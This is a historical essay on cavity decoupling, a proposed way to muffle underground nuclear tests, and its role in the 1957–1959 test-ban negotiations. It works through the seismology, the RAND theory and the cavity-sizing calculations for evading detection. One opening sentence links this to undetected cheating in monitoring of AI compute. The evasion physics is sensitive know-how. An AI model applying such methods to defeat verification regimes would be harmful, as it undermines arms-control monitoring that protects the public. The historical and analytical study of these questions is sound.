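# Cavity decoupling and the politics of hypothetical nuclear test evasion

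## How a test ban came to depend on seismology, 1957 to 1958

Cavity decoupling is a proposed way of hiding an underground nuclear test by setting off the device in a cavity so large that the surrounding rock takes little damage. This produces a weaker seismic signal than a device packed tightly against the rock would. American physicists introduced the idea into the debate over a nuclear test ban in 1959, before anyone had tried it. Opponents of a comprehensive ban have relied on it in their arguments ever since, and in 2026 the United States accused China of using it. Similar scenarios of undetected cheating now come up when governments consider monitoring the computing power used to train AI models.

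By the end of 1958, governments had settled on seismology to monitor underground tests, so a treaty depended on what seismologists could promise to detect. Muffling an explosion would have mattered little if governments had had another way to monitor these tests.

An explosion's yield is its energy, expressed in tons or kilotons (kt) of TNT. The Hiroshima bomb yielded about 15 kt. Seismologists measure the seismic signal as magnitude, on a logarithmic scale where one unit means a tenfold change in amplitude. No single formula links yield and magnitude, because the signal also depends on the rock and on how closely the device touches it. A tamped (or coupled) explosion, in close contact with the rock, sends out the full signal.

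Two distinctions run through the dispute. Detecting an event means noticing that it happened, while identifying it means telling an explosion from an earthquake. Monitoring covers what instruments and inspectors can observe, while verification is the judgement of whether that is enough for a treaty. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, trace a lasting problem to the blurring of monitoring and verification, in which governments asked scientists what instruments could do and the answers turned into rulings on whether that was acceptable, which is a political question.

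### Fallout and the Rainier test

The demand for a test ban began with fallout. In 1954 the 15-megaton American Bravo test contaminated a Japanese fishing boat and killed one man aboard. Over the next few years the United States insisted on a working control system before any agreement, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. At talks in London in 1957, the Soviet delegation unexpectedly accepted control posts on Soviet territory and a British suggestion that technical groups study how to monitor a ban.

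Fallout also drove the testers underground. Gerald Johnson, who ran the test programme of the Livermore weapons laboratory, recalled waiting up to three weeks in 1956 for winds that would carry the debris somewhere acceptable. On 19 September 1957 the United States fired Rainier, a 1.7 kt device, at the Nevada Test Site. It was the first underground nuclear explosion to keep all its radioactive products in the ground. Containment solved the fallout problem but made tests harder to monitor, because a well-contained shot releases only seismic waves, with no debris to sample and no sound or radio pulse to record.

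The distance at which stations had detected Rainier's seismic waves was immediately disputed. The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which ran the American weapons programme, announced that stations had detected them no further than 250 miles (about 400 km) away. After scientists protested, it raised the figure to 3,700 km, based on a record from Alaska. But Richards and Zavales point out that the Alaskan seismogram shows many wiggles of about the same size in the same 24 hours. Around ten earthquakes a day produce waves comparable to Rainier's, so a wiggle at one station is weak evidence until analysts can match it with wiggles at other stations and assign them all to one event.

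For the next year, almost every claim about monitoring underground explosions was based on this one small shot in one kind of rock, volcanic tuff, which was a poor basis for generalising. *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians* (Jacobson and Stein, 1966) reports that by 1962 American scientists had learned that the same explosion produces a signal about seven times smaller in loose alluvium than in tuff, and fourteen times smaller than in granite.

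A panel under the physicist Hans Bethe made the first official attempt to generalise, and reported to the National Security Council in March 1958. *Memorandum From Lay to the NSC* (Lay, 1958) circulated its papers. In one of them, AFOAT-1, the Air Force office that tracked foreign nuclear tests, sketched a network of about 70 stations in the Soviet Union and China, 43 of them seismic. AFOAT-1 estimated that the network would detect underground explosions of 1 kt or more with 90 to 100 per cent certainty, but could not identify them as nuclear. About 2,100 earthquakes a year in the two countries matched explosions of 1 to 5 kt. Analysts could recognise about 85 per cent of these as natural, leaving roughly 300 a year for inspection teams to investigate. Limiting inspections to events of 5 kt and above reduced the number to 35.

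### The Conference of Experts

On 31 March 1958 the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. President Eisenhower responded by offering technical talks. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev objected that a test ban was a political matter, but in May he relented and agreed to them. Eisenhower had called such studies "the necessary preliminaries to putting political decisions actually into effect". The Soviets took this to mean that a treaty would automatically follow the talks, while the Americans took it to mean that the talks were meant to establish whether a treaty was feasible.

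The Conference of Experts met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August 1958, with scientists from four Western and four Eastern countries. They had little trouble with tests in the air and the oceans. Underground tests were much harder, and determined the size of the whole monitoring system. Barth notes in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* that the experts had to extrapolate from the Rainier test alone.

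To tell explosions from earthquakes, they relied mainly on the first motion of the P-wave, the fastest seismic wave and so the first to arrive. An explosion pushes outward on all sides, so the ground should first move up at every station. An earthquake pushes in some directions and pulls in others, so the ground should first move down at some stations. A clear downward first motion therefore shows that the event was an earthquake, but a set of upward ones does not show that it was a bomb, because there may be no station where the ground moved down, or its record may be too noisy to read. In March, AFOAT-1 had already doubted that first motion would be much use at long range for explosions below 5 kt.

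Identification therefore depended on how many stations could record a clear first motion. The Western delegates estimated that existing seismic stations could detect and identify 5 per cent of events equivalent to 1 kt or more, 50 per cent of those of 5 kt or more, and 90 per cent of those of 20 kt or more. The American physicists Richard Latter and Harold Brown calculated that reaching 90 per cent for events of 1 kt or more would take about 650 stations worldwide, if each event required a readable first motion at five stations. The Soviets proposed 100 to 110 stations, supplemented by existing earthquake observatories. Western scientists replied that a violator running its own observatory could make an explosion look like an earthquake by switching a few wires.

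The conference resolved the impasse by relaxing its target from 1 kt to 5 kt. William Penney, who led the British delegation, proposed 160 to 170 land-based control posts, each with an array of about ten seismometers, plus about ten ships. The posts would stand about 1,000 km apart in earthquake-prone areas and further apart elsewhere, with 15 to 20 of them in the Soviet Union. The experts agreed that this "Geneva system" would identify 90 per cent of events equivalent to 5 kt or more. Estimates of how many would remain unidentified ranged from 20 a year (Soviet) to 100 a year (American).

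### Why inspection was so hard to settle

Inspectors would have to visit the sites of those 20 to 100 events. Herbert Scoville, the CIA's member of the Bethe panel, gave the fullest explanation in *Policing a Nuclear Test Ban*. Without inspection, he wrote, nobody could positively identify a deep underground explosion, even one of high yield, because the tester could always call it an earthquake. Seismic records would place an event within a radius of about five miles, an area of some 200 square kilometres. Inspectors would search that area for recently used mine shafts, excavations, instruments and the traffic that supplies a test. To prove a violation, they might have to drill many hundreds of feet for a radioactive sample.

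Scoville did not expect inspectors to catch every violation, but he thought a violator could never feel safe if they visited all the unidentified events above 5 kt and a random selection of smaller ones. He also judged that the Soviets had no plan to cheat. They had pressed for a system sensitive down to 1 kt, which a country planning to cheat would be unlikely to want, and he expected them to abandon a moratorium openly rather than risk getting caught.

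The Soviet delegation accepted inspection in principle but disagreed with the West over who would order it. The West wanted every suspicious unidentified event to lead to a visit, while the Soviets wanted the control commission to decide case by case, with a veto for each member. Moscow said it feared espionage, and that fear had some basis. The CIA's contribution to the papers that Lay circulated described the wider intelligence that stations and mobile teams would gather inside the Soviet Union as a "bonus". Khrushchev had a different worry, which he could not state in public. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) quotes his memoirs, in which he wrote that inspectors "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position".

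If seismologists raised their estimate of the number of unidentified earthquakes, the United States would ask for more inspections, and the Soviet Union would be less willing to sign a test ban.

### What Hardtack II did to the estimates

The day after the conference closed, Eisenhower proposed that treaty negotiations begin on 31 October 1958 and offered to suspend tests for a year from that date. All three nuclear powers then hurried to test while they could. The American series in Nevada, Hardtack II, had 37 shots, including the first underground explosions since Rainier that were large enough to compare with it. Barth counts seven underground shots, five of which produced significant seismic waves. Richards and Zavales count eight, and think only Logan (5 kt) and Blanca (19 kt, or 22 kt in Barth's account) gave good enough data to assess the Geneva system.

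American seismologists drew two unwelcome conclusions. They decided that Rainier's magnitude had been nearer 4.06 than 4.25, because the seven best stations near the shot had given unusually large readings. They also found that first motion had to be three times as large as the background noise to be readable, not twice as large, as they had assumed. The change in magnitude was smaller than the stated uncertainty of 0.4 on either figure, but it mattered because small earthquakes are far more common than large ones. If a 1 kt explosion makes a smaller signal than people had thought, it could be mistaken for many more earthquakes.

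When the two sides' scientists met again at the end of 1959, they fitted different lines to the Hardtack data. With M for magnitude and Y for yield in kilotons, the Americans proposed M = 3.65 + log Y and the Soviets M = 4.2 + ⅔ log Y. The lines cross at about 45 kt and separate at smaller yields, and at 1 kt the American magnitude is about half a unit lower. From this the Americans concluded that 25,000 earthquakes a year worldwide were larger than a 1 kt explosion. The Soviets first estimated 7,400 and later cut this to 3,000. The experts of 1958 had estimated 10,000.

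On 5 January 1959 the chief American negotiator, James Wadsworth, gave his Soviet counterpart the preliminary results. The number of earthquakes equivalent to a given yield might be ten to fifteen times higher than the experts had believed. The Geneva system would identify 90 per cent of events of about 20 kt or more, rather than 5 kt or more, and keeping the threshold at 5 kt would require far more stations. Secretary of State John Foster Dulles expected the Soviets to see the reversal as a breach of faith.

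A few weeks later Carl Romney, an Air Force seismologist, gave Congress the figures that came to be accepted. He testified that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year worldwide would be indistinguishable from a 5 kt explosion, including 100 to 500 in the Soviet Union and China. Less than a year earlier, AFOAT-1 had put the number for those two countries at 35. Richards and Zavales write that by the early 1970s it had become clear that the true number was approximately zero.

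Romney made several errors, all of which made monitoring look harder. He estimated that 20,000 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more occur each year, while the modern figure is about 7,500. He thought a dense world network could detect events reliably only down to magnitude 4 or 4.5, but the limit is closer to 3 to 3.5. His relation between magnitude and yield, apparently m = 3.9 + ⅔ log Y, made magnitude 4.75 equivalent to 19 kt. Seismologists later found that this magnitude corresponds to about 10 kt in Nevada's wet tuff and only 2.5 kt at the main Soviet test site.

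The count of Soviet earthquakes had a particularly weak basis. Jacobson and Stein report that American analysts had extrapolated it from records made in 1932 and 1936. With better data in 1962, the analysts cut their yearly estimate from 100 to 40 earthquakes above magnitude 4.75, and from 600 to 170 above magnitude 4. Burr and Montford add that the mistake took years to come out because the Air Force's work was so highly classified, although Soviet scientists had challenged the figures from the start.

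Better counting alone would not have brought Romney's number to zero. Most of the remaining improvement came from more sensitive networks and from a method of identification that seismologists worked out in the 1960s. The method uses surface waves, which are on average more than six times stronger from an earthquake than from an explosion with P-waves of the same size. Romney could not have known how well this would work. But in the same month as Wadsworth's announcement, the Panel on Seismic Improvement (1959), a group of American scientists that included Romney, estimated conservatively that surface waves could already identify a quarter of the earthquakes equivalent to 5 kt or more.

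### Teller's complaint

Edward Teller, the physicist who directed the Livermore laboratory and opposed a test ban, objected instead that the experts had compared explosions with earthquakes as if the tester would not try to hide the test. He had already accused the Bethe panel of ignoring deliberate evasion, and he and other critics now said the same of the Geneva conference.

Teller's charge that the experts had overlooked cheating was too strong in the case of the Bethe panel. Its papers included an appendix by Brown and Bethe on concealing underground tests, and the CIA's contribution discussed secret Soviet testing at some length. The Geneva experts also considered some forms of cheating. Scoville describes arguments over falsified seismic records and over shielding a bomb to suppress its radio pulse, but he mentions no discussion of weakening the seismic wave at its source. The Panel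 on Seismic Improvement knew of that possibility by January 1959 and expressly left it aside. Teller was right on this point, because the official estimates described what a network could do against an ordinary tamped shot.

He had been arguing inside the government since at least August 1958, when the experts were still in Geneva, that a tester could "dampen" the seismic signal, though Carson Mark of the Los Alamos laboratory disagreed. In *Foreign Affairs* earlier that year, he had compared the tester and the monitor to a bootlegger and the police, and wrote that "the bootlegger has a great advantage". He did not yet have a worked-out method, but at his suggestion physicists at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the Air Force, had begun to look for one.

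## The theory of the big hole, 1959

By March 1959 the RAND physicists had a method, which Albert Latter, whose brother Richard had helped calculate the 650-station network at Geneva, described with three colleagues (LeLevier, Martinelli and McMillan) in RAND report R-348, *A Method of Concealing Underground Nuclear Explosions*. They claimed that a device fired in a large enough hole in salt or hard rock would produce a seismic signal up to 300 times weaker than if it were packed into volcanic tuff, as Rainier had been. Later writers usually give a factor of about 70, which comes from Sterling, an American nuclear experiment of 1966.

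The idea of using a hole predated R-348. Brown and Bethe, in *Concealment and Detection of Nuclear Tests Underground*, their appendix for the Bethe panel, had suggested that a large excavated chamber might cut the signal tenfold. They mentioned salt domes, large bulbous bodies of salt in which engineers might excavate tens or even hundreds of millions of cubic feet. They expected the method to suit small tests best. A 5 kt explosion might pass for half a kiloton, but making 50 kt look like 5 kt would be harder, because a cave has to be smaller at great depth to stay open. They gave no theory for the factor of ten. Latter's group supplied a rule for how large the hole had to be and a calculation of how much it would reduce the signal, supported by computer calculations that RAND had begun in 1958.

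The Panel on Seismic Improvement, a government panel often called the Berkner Panel after its chairman, the physicist Lloyd Berkner, was already checking the theory that month. It met on 5 and 6 March, with Latter and Bethe among its members. Berkner sent the panel's analysis to James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, in *Memorandum From Berkner to Killian*. The panel had considered many other evasion methods, from firing during a large earthquake to venting the explosion into tunnels, and judged the cavity the most promising.

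### What a tamped shot does to rock

Drilling at Rainier had shown what happens without a cavity. According to Brown and Bethe, the 1.7 kt explosion melted the rock around it and pushed out a hole 55 feet (17 m) in radius, which soon collapsed. From there out to 130 feet (40 m), the explosion crushed the tuff so badly that the drillers could not bring up a core. Only about 1 per cent of the energy went into seismic waves.

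Distant stations record a much simpler version of the ground motion near an explosion, because the earth filters out rapid vibrations over long distances and lets slow ones through. Latter, Martinelli and Teller based a simple model on this fact in *A seismic scaling law for underground explosions* (1959). They assumed that the zone of damaged rock looks much the same for every explosion and that the undamaged rock beyond it transmits only low-frequency waves. Mathews and McMillan give the resulting rule in *The Effect of Plasticity on Decoupling of Underground Explosions*, a 1960 RAND study. The strength of the distant low-frequency signal is proportional to the permanent increase in volume of any sphere that encloses all the damaged rock.

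The Rainier shot illustrates the rule. Berkner's memorandum records that rock 110 m from the shot moved outward by 15 cm. Over a whole sphere of that radius, this comes to about 23,000 cubic metres, close to the 20,000 or so cubic metres of the hole that the explosion opened. The explosion pushed rock outward to form the hole, and the surrounding rock passed the displacement on, so the growth that mattered at a distance was roughly the size of the hole.

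### What the cavity changes

If a large enough hole is there already, the explosion does not have to make one. The energy crosses the cavity as radiation and as a shock wave, and within a fraction of a second it has spread through the gas inside. Most of it ends up as gas pressure instead of melting and deforming rock. For a large cavity the average pressure is

P = (γ − 1)E/V,

where E is the energy of the explosion, V is the volume of the cavity and γ is a number that describes how a gas's pressure depends on the energy it holds. Lamb (1960), in *Some Seismic Effects of Underground Explosions in Cavities*, written at Los Alamos, used γ = 1.2 for the hot gas.

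This pressure stretches the wall outward. As long as the rock stays within its elastic limit, meaning that it would spring back if the pressure fell, the stretch is small and easy to calculate. The wall of a spherical cavity of radius a moves out by Pa/4μ, where μ is the rigidity of the rock. Multiplying by the area of the wall gives the growth in volume, πa³P/μ. The pressure itself depends on the radius, through V, and when the formula for P goes into this expression the radius cancels:

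growth in volume = 3(γ − 1)E/4μ.

A bigger cavity has a lower pressure but more wall for the gas to push on, and the two effects offset each other exactly. Enlarging the hole beyond a certain size therefore does not weaken the signal any further, and the signal never drops to zero. The Berkner Panel reached the first conclusion by its own route and remarked that once the hole is big enough to keep the rock elastic, "it no longer matters how big it is chosen". The National Research Council's *Dealing with Evasive Underground Nuclear Testing* (2012) makes both points in defining full decoupling, which requires only that the explosion does not stress the rock beyond its elastic limit. Decoupling is partial when the cavity is too small for that.

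A rough calculation shows where a number like 300 could come from. Mathews and McMillan took the rigidity of salt to be about 10 gigapascals. *Calculations on Seismic Coupling of Underground Explosions in Salt* (Heusinkveld, 1981) used 13.9. With these values, a 1.7 kt explosion in a large salt cavity would make the surrounding rock expand by about 80 to 110 cubic metres, compared with 23,000 at Rainier, a ratio of between 210 and 300. The calculation ignores the different speeds at which waves travel through tuff and salt, so its close agreement with R-348 is partly luck, but it does explain the approximate size of the effect.

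### Why the wall must stay elastic

None of the above holds if the wall cracks or flows, because the rock then expands permanently, as it does around a tamped shot. Mathews and McMillan worked through the ways this could happen.

Rock is strong in compression but weak in tension. The weight of the overlying rock holds the wall of a deep cavity together by pressing on it from all sides. In an empty spherical cavity, this produces a compressive stress around the wall, called the hoop stress, of one and a half times the surrounding pressure. Gas inside the cavity reduces the hoop stress by half the gas pressure, so a sound wall goes into tension, and may crack, only when the gas pressure exceeds three times the pressure of the overlying rock. If the wall already has cracks, gas can enter them and force them open once its pressure exceeds that of the rock.

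The strictest limit came from the first instant of the explosion, when the shock wave rebounds off the wall and causes a brief spike before the pressure evens out. In *More Nuclear Explosions in Cavities*, Brode (1968) calculated a peak wall pressure of about 68 megapascals (MPa) for 1.7 kt in a cavity of 40 m radius containing only thin water vapour. The formula for the average pressure gives about 5 MPa in the same cavity. The spike is too short to add much to the distant signal directly, but it can make the rock flow. To guard against this, Latter's group required 70,000 cubic metres of cavity per kiloton for salt at a depth of about 1 km. This is equivalent to keeping the average gas pressure below half the pressure of the rock above, a rule later known as the Latter criterion.

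### How large a hole

The overlying rock exerts a pressure of ρgh, where ρ is the density of the rock, g the acceleration of gravity and h the depth. At a depth of 1 km in salt, which has a density of about 2,200 kilograms per cubic metre, the pressure is about 22 MPa.

A 1 kt explosion releases 4.2 × 10¹² joules. In a cavity at that depth with a radius of 25 m, and so a volume of about 65,000 cubic metres, the gas pressure would be about 13 MPa if γ = 1.2, or 60 per cent of the pressure of the rock. That is well below the pressure at which gas would force open existing cracks, but slightly above the Latter criterion, which would require a radius of about 26 m. Scaling from the 1966 experiment, the National Research Council estimated a lower pressure, about 10 MPa, for a cavity of the same size and depth. This would just satisfy the criterion, so the uncertainty in the pressure matters more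 here than a metre of radius.

To keep the pressure the same for a larger explosion, the cavity's volume must increase in proportion to the yield, so its radius grows as the cube root of the yield. A 10 kt explosion needs a radius of about 54 m and a 100 kt explosion about 116 m. Although the radius for 100 kt is less than five times the radius for 1 kt, the tester has to remove a hundred times as much salt, about 6.5 million cubic metres, and keep open a hole 232 m across. Latter (1960) reported in *Concealment of Underground Explosions* that expert construction engineers thought cavities for 100 kt were feasible.

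Doubling the depth doubles the pressure the rock can hold, so the same explosion needs half the volume, provided the cavity stays open. The Berkner Panel was more cautious about pressure than Latter's group. It assumed the rock would withstand 50 atmospheres (about 5 MPa), which raised the radius for 1 kt to 33 m and the volume to 150,000 cubic metres, more than twice the RAND figure.

Few physicists now dispute the principle. In Forum on Physics & Society, a scientist who had chaired a government panel on testing in space called the theory "undeniably correct" and then discussed the difficulty of building so large a cavity undetected and keeping it from collapsing.

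### Three hundred times weaker than what?

The decoupling factor is the low-frequency seismic amplitude of a tamped explosion divided by that of an explosion of the same yield in a cavity. It therefore depends on which tamped explosion is used for comparison. R-348 compared a cavity in salt with a tamped shot in tuff. *Project Cowboy* (Adams and Allen 1960), the report on the first American cavity experiments, gives 132 as the prediction of Latter's theory when both shots are in salt. More than half of the apparent difference between this figure and R-348's comes from the change of rock around the tamped shot, not from doubt about the cavity, because on Latter's account a tamped shot produces a signal two or three times weaker in salt than in tuff.

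Heusinkveld's later calculations give some support to this. Using a computer model adjusted to fit a nuclear test in salt, he found a permanent increase in volume equivalent to about 6,300 cubic metres per kiloton for a tamped shot and about 63 for a shot in a large cavity, a ratio of 100. The increase for Rainier was about 13,000 cubic metres per kiloton, twice that for tamped salt. His model also showed that a very small hole, about 2 m in radius for 1 kt, could produce a slightly stronger signal than no hole at all.

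Latter preferred 300 because the Geneva experts had based their estimates on Rainier. That made sense for judging which tests the Geneva system would miss, since a tester who moved to a salt cavity would benefit from both the salt and the cavity. But the figure is easy to misread as a property of the hole alone, when it also depends on the rock used for comparison. Given the differences between rocks that American scientists had found by 1962, the figure for the same hole would be about 600 compared with a tamped shot in granite and only about 43 compared with one in loose alluvium.

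Nobody could confidently predict what would happen in a hole that was too small. Latter recalled a conjecture that decoupling would disappear entirely as soon as the rock passed its elastic limit. Mathews and McMillan considered this a reasonable worry because salt under too much stress begins to behave like a liquid, which transmits pressure almost undiminished. Yet their calculations for a gas pressure five times that of the overlying rock showed the decoupling factor shrinking by 2.8 with one approximation to the strength of salt and by 8.2 with another. The answer depended on how salt deep underground responds to sudden loads, and they lacked good data on this.

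### Amplitude is not yield

A decoupling factor of 70 lowers an explosion's seismic magnitude by 1.85 units, and a factor of 300 lowers it by about 2.5 units.

If the yield could simply be divided by the decoupling factor, a fully decoupled 1 kt explosion with a factor of 70 would look like a tamped explosion of about 15 tons. Barth reasons similarly from the factor of 300 when he writes that the Geneva system would have missed an explosion with 20 times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb, or 300 kt. The Berkner Panel multiplied the Geneva threshold of 5 kt by its own theoretical factor of 700 to get a hidden explosion of 3.5 megatons, though it added that the size and cost of the hole would make such a test very difficult.

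The shortcut of dividing the yield by the decoupling factor is valid only if amplitude is directly proportional to yield. Latter, Martinelli and Teller thought that it was, roughly, and the American formula of 1959 rests on the same assumption, since its coefficient for log Y is 1. Seismologists later found that magnitude rises more slowly with yield. In the formulas that Richards and Zavales quote, the coefficient is 0.81 for the Nevada Test Site and 0.75 for the main Soviet site. If the coefficient is b, a decoupling factor D divides the apparent yield by D raised to the power 1/b. A decoupling factor of 70 therefore divides the apparent yield by about 190 in the Nevada formula and about 290 in the Soviet one. The decoupled 1 kt explosion would look like a tamped explosion of about 5 tons or 3.5 tons, not 15.

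So the shortcut can understate how well a cavity hides an explosion. But these formulas come from much larger tests, and extending them down to a few tons is risky. It is safer to state the effect in amplitude or magnitude and to use yield only for a particular site.

A more familiar error from the same shortcut is to overstate what decoupling can hide. The National Research Council quotes the claim that a 70 kt test can be made to look like a 1 kt test, which monitors will not detect, and calls it "doubly false". Nobody could fully decouple a 70 kt explosion, and the present treaty's monitoring system would detect a 1 kt signal with high confidence. The factor of 70 comes from a 0.38 kt explosion, and measuring it at that yield does not show that anyone can build the cavity for an explosion nearly two hundred times larger.

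### Why muffling weakens at high frequencies

The decoupling factor is defined at low frequencies because a cavity reduces high-frequency waves less. An explosion sends out waves of roughly equal strength up to a frequency called the corner frequency, and progressively weaker waves above it. A larger source has a lower corner frequency. The source of a tamped shot is in effect the whole zone of damaged rock, whereas the source of a fully decoupled shot is only the cavity, so its corner frequency is higher.

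In a computed example from the National Research Council for a 10 kt explosion, the tamped explosion's signal begins to fall off above 2 hertz (cycles per second) and the decoupled explosion's signal above 12.5 hertz. The decoupling factor therefore drops from about 70 at low frequencies to about 15 at 10 hertz. Signals from a smaller explosion begin to fall off at higher frequencies, so for 1 kt the factor falls to 30 at about 15 hertz and to 10 at about 25 hertz.

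Whether this helps the monitor depends on how close the stations are. The Berkner Panel noted that the Geneva system had to rely on signals from more than 2,000 km away, and that only frequencies below about 1 hertz traveled that far easily. At those frequencies the tester would get nearly the full benefit of the cavity. The panel also considered adding stations 170 km apart, which could record frequencies around 10 hertz. It expected the theoretical decoupling factor for a 1 kt explosion to fall from 700 to 350 against that network. This was a modest loss for the tester, but the panel had found a weakness that monitors could exploit without finding the hole. Modern stations often record frequencies up to 20 hertz where the rock transmits waves well, including in most of Russia and the area around the Chinese test site.

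### What nobody had tested

In March 1959 the case for decoupling was a calculation that assumed a perfectly spherical cavity in ideal rock. The Berkner Panel's members largely accepted the calculation but said openly that they knew little about real rock.

Their most serious doubt concerned the cavity wall. They did not know how much pressure it could withstand before it ceased to be elastic, or how often deep rock contained cracks that would open under pressure. They wrote, "We are entirely ignorant on the occurrence of cracks in rock", but hoped that salt would be unusually free of them, especially where water had dissolved out the cavity.

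The following year, Lamb found a further difficulty with the simple calculation, which assumes that the surrounding rock presses equally from every side. Rock that bears the weight above it but cannot spread sideways presses less strongly from the sides than from above. Lamb calculated that the hoop stress at the top and bottom of a spherical cavity might then be only 0.11 or 0.38 of ρgh, the pressure of the overlying rock, depending on the rock's elastic properties. For the 1 kt cavity described earlier, this means about 2.4 or 8.2 MPa of compression in the wall. The explosion would reduce this compression by about 6.4 MPa. A wall that started with 8.2 MPa would just hold, but one that started with 2.4 MPa would go into tension and might crack, even though the gas pressure was well below ρgh. Lamb also found that ordinary underground conditions could remove the protective stress entirely.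 A tester would have to measure the stresses at the site very carefully before digging.

The panel wanted the energy to reach the wall mainly as radiation, without a strong shock, which meant filling the cavity with a light gas such as hydrogen or pumping out most of the air. It had not calculated the effect of any remaining shock or of bomb debris striking the wall. With thin air in the cavity, the temperature at the wall would exceed 100,000 degrees. The heat might boil off the surface so violently that the recoil added to the seismic wave. The panel thought this effect was probably unimportant but suggested putting thin foils in the cavity to absorb heat if it proved significant.

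It had not worked out the long-period surface waves either, although these might help stations detect the explosion. One comparison also looked wrong, because the theory predicted a ground shock about 30 times weaker than instruments had recorded from open-air explosions of the same yield, which one would expect to shake the ground less. One explanation was that the blast from an air burst sweeps along the ground at close to the speed of seismic surface waves, and so keeps feeding energy into them. In March 1959 the panel could only call the result a paradox that somebody should clear up.

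The panel's theory gave a factor of 700, more than twice RAND's figure, because the panel used different values for the rock. But in its report of 16 March the panel concluded only that a suitable chamber could reduce the signal "by a factor of ten or more". Richards and Zavales present this as a less pessimistic estimate than Latter's, with the apparent yield probably falling tenfold. However, the panel referred to the signal, not the yield, and gave ten as a minimum. It added that a much greater reduction was possible in principle, but that only experiments could show how much of it a tester would get.

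The evidence for even the minimum reduction, a factor of ten, was thin. The panel pointed to Evans and Tamalpais, two shots of about the same yield in the Hardtack II series. The signal from Evans was ten times weaker, although nobody had tried to weaken it. This difference was a good reason to doubt any simple relation between yield and signal, but it was little evidence of what a cavity would do. The factor of 300 rested on a model, and at that point a prudent official could have planned for either figure.

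The panel recommended an immediate series of experiments, starting with chemical explosives. It said that checking whether all the conditions for decoupling held would "undoubtedly require full-scale nuclear shots", but the United States had suspended nuclear testing the previous autumn.

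## The big hole in the Geneva negotiations, 1959 to 1963

The theory of the big hole reached Eisenhower's advisers in January 1959, just over two months after treaty negotiations began in Geneva. The President's Science Advisory Committee was visiting Livermore, where Teller hoped to convince its members that the Geneva system could not stop a clever violator. Jacobson and Stein describe some of the schemes his colleagues had thought up, such as firing a device inside a mountain, in a porous container like an eggshell, or in one that could expand like a lung. Albert Latter's cavity was so much more convincing that Teller decided to present only that. The committee, including Bethe, accepted the theory in general terms at once.

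The United States now knew of a possible way to evade the treaty it was negotiating, and it had to decide whether to tell the Soviet Union.

### Whether to tell the Soviets

American officials had settled a similar question days earlier, on 30 December 1958, when they met to discuss the Hardtack II data, which made earthquakes and explosions look harder to tell apart. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group*, they agreed to take the data to the Soviet delegation the following Monday and to tell the American public only afterwards. Even AEC chairman John McCone, whose agency wanted to ban only atmospheric tests at first, thought good faith with the Soviets was worth the risk of a press leak.

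Officials kept the cavity theory secret for most of 1959. Latter's paper circulated within the government from 30 March, but it was not declassified until 20 October, and the public first saw it on 22 December. Officials delayed publication partly because they feared the Soviet Union would learn from it how to evade the treaty.

The secrecy was only partial. In June the United States gave the Geneva conference the Berkner Panel's findings, which included an estimate that decoupling could weaken the signal at least tenfold but no explanation of the theory. Jacobson and Stein call this figure grossly misleading, because Latter and Bethe had both given the panel far higher estimates. That seems harsh, since the panel had no experiments to go on. But nobody reading the findings in June could have guessed how much the idea worried American scientists.

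The secrecy also distorted the debate at home. People who feared cavities had to argue in public from the Hardtack data, which was a weaker argument, and treaty supporters could not answer the objection about cavities because they had never heard it. Wolfgang Panofsky, a physicist and government adviser who took part in the Geneva talks, told Congress in April 1960 that Americans had probably overemphasised the change in Rainier's magnitude, since the uncertainty about how many small earthquakes occur was considerably larger.

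*Memorandum From Killian to Kistiakowsky* makes the clearest case for telling the Soviets everything. Killian, writing to George Kistiakowsky, his successor as science adviser, wanted the United States to begin by disclosing the "Latter Hole" in full, including the doubts about it, and then propose joint experiments, including nuclear ones. He thought that nothing less would convince anyone that the theory was right, wrong or partly right. If the experiments showed very large decoupling factors, the United States might have to drastically change or drop its plans for banning underground tests. If the factors turned out much smaller, it would have a solid basis for designing a monitoring system.

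The State Department's draft position already included disclosure and experiments, but Killian disagreed with the order. He wanted to do both before deciding whether to propose a ban limited to the atmosphere. He hoped the experiments would take two years rather than three to five.

He also saw a diplomatic advantage, since a Soviet refusal would leave the United States in a much stronger position before the world. But if the Soviet government accepted, it would have to approve nuclear explosions at a conference meant to end them, and it would be helping to find out whether the treaty it wanted could be enforced.

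The Americans told the British government about the theory in the summer of 1959. British scientists then fired small charges of TNT in cavities, and their results tended to support Latter. This was awkward for the government, because Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wanted a treaty and faced an election, and the public strongly favoured a ban. Macmillan had already tried to get around the dispute over earthquakes by suggesting to Khrushchev a fixed annual quota of inspections, from three to more than twenty. Yevgeny Fedorov, the geophysicist who led the Soviet scientists at Geneva, had first suggested a quota in a private conversation with a British diplomat. Khrushchev endorsed the idea in April 1959, when he rejected Eisenhower's offer of a ban limited to the atmosphere.

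### Technical Working Group II

The two sides' scientists finally discussed the cavity at Technical Working Group II, which held 21 meetings in Geneva between 25 November and 18 December 1959. James Fisk of Bell Telephone Laboratories led the Americans, and Fedorov again led the Soviets. The Americans wanted to revise the 1958 estimates of what the Geneva system could detect. Fedorov was there to defend those estimates because the negotiations rested on them.

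Bethe and Latter presented the theory in the second week. Latter opposed a test ban, but Bethe favoured one, and the American delegation thought it useful to have a known supporter explain the problem. Jacobson and Stein report that Bethe had told the Conference of Experts in 1958 that a cavity could not muffle the seismic signal, and he now had to admit that his calculations were "not correct". His earlier statement is hard to reconcile with the tenfold reduction that he and Brown had suggested to the Bethe panel a few months before the conference.

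Bethe later wrote that he had felt "deeply embarrassed" because the presentation implied that the Soviets were capable of cheating on a massive scale. Latter had fewer qualms. He and Teller had warned in their 1958 book, *Our Nuclear Future*, that secret Soviet tests might well follow an agreement.

According to Bethe, the Soviet scientists seemed stunned. Fedorov questioned whether the agenda allowed the subject, and Barth writes that he at first refused to discuss it. When the Americans insisted, his colleagues attacked the physics. The seismologist Konstantin Gubkin concluded that a big cavity would have essentially no effect on the signal. Mikhail Sadovsky suggested that it might even make the signal stronger. That can happen with a very small hole, but Latter's theory was about large ones. Fedorov attacked Latter personally, bringing up the book and asking Fisk whether Latter had come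 to help end weapons testing or to prevent its end.

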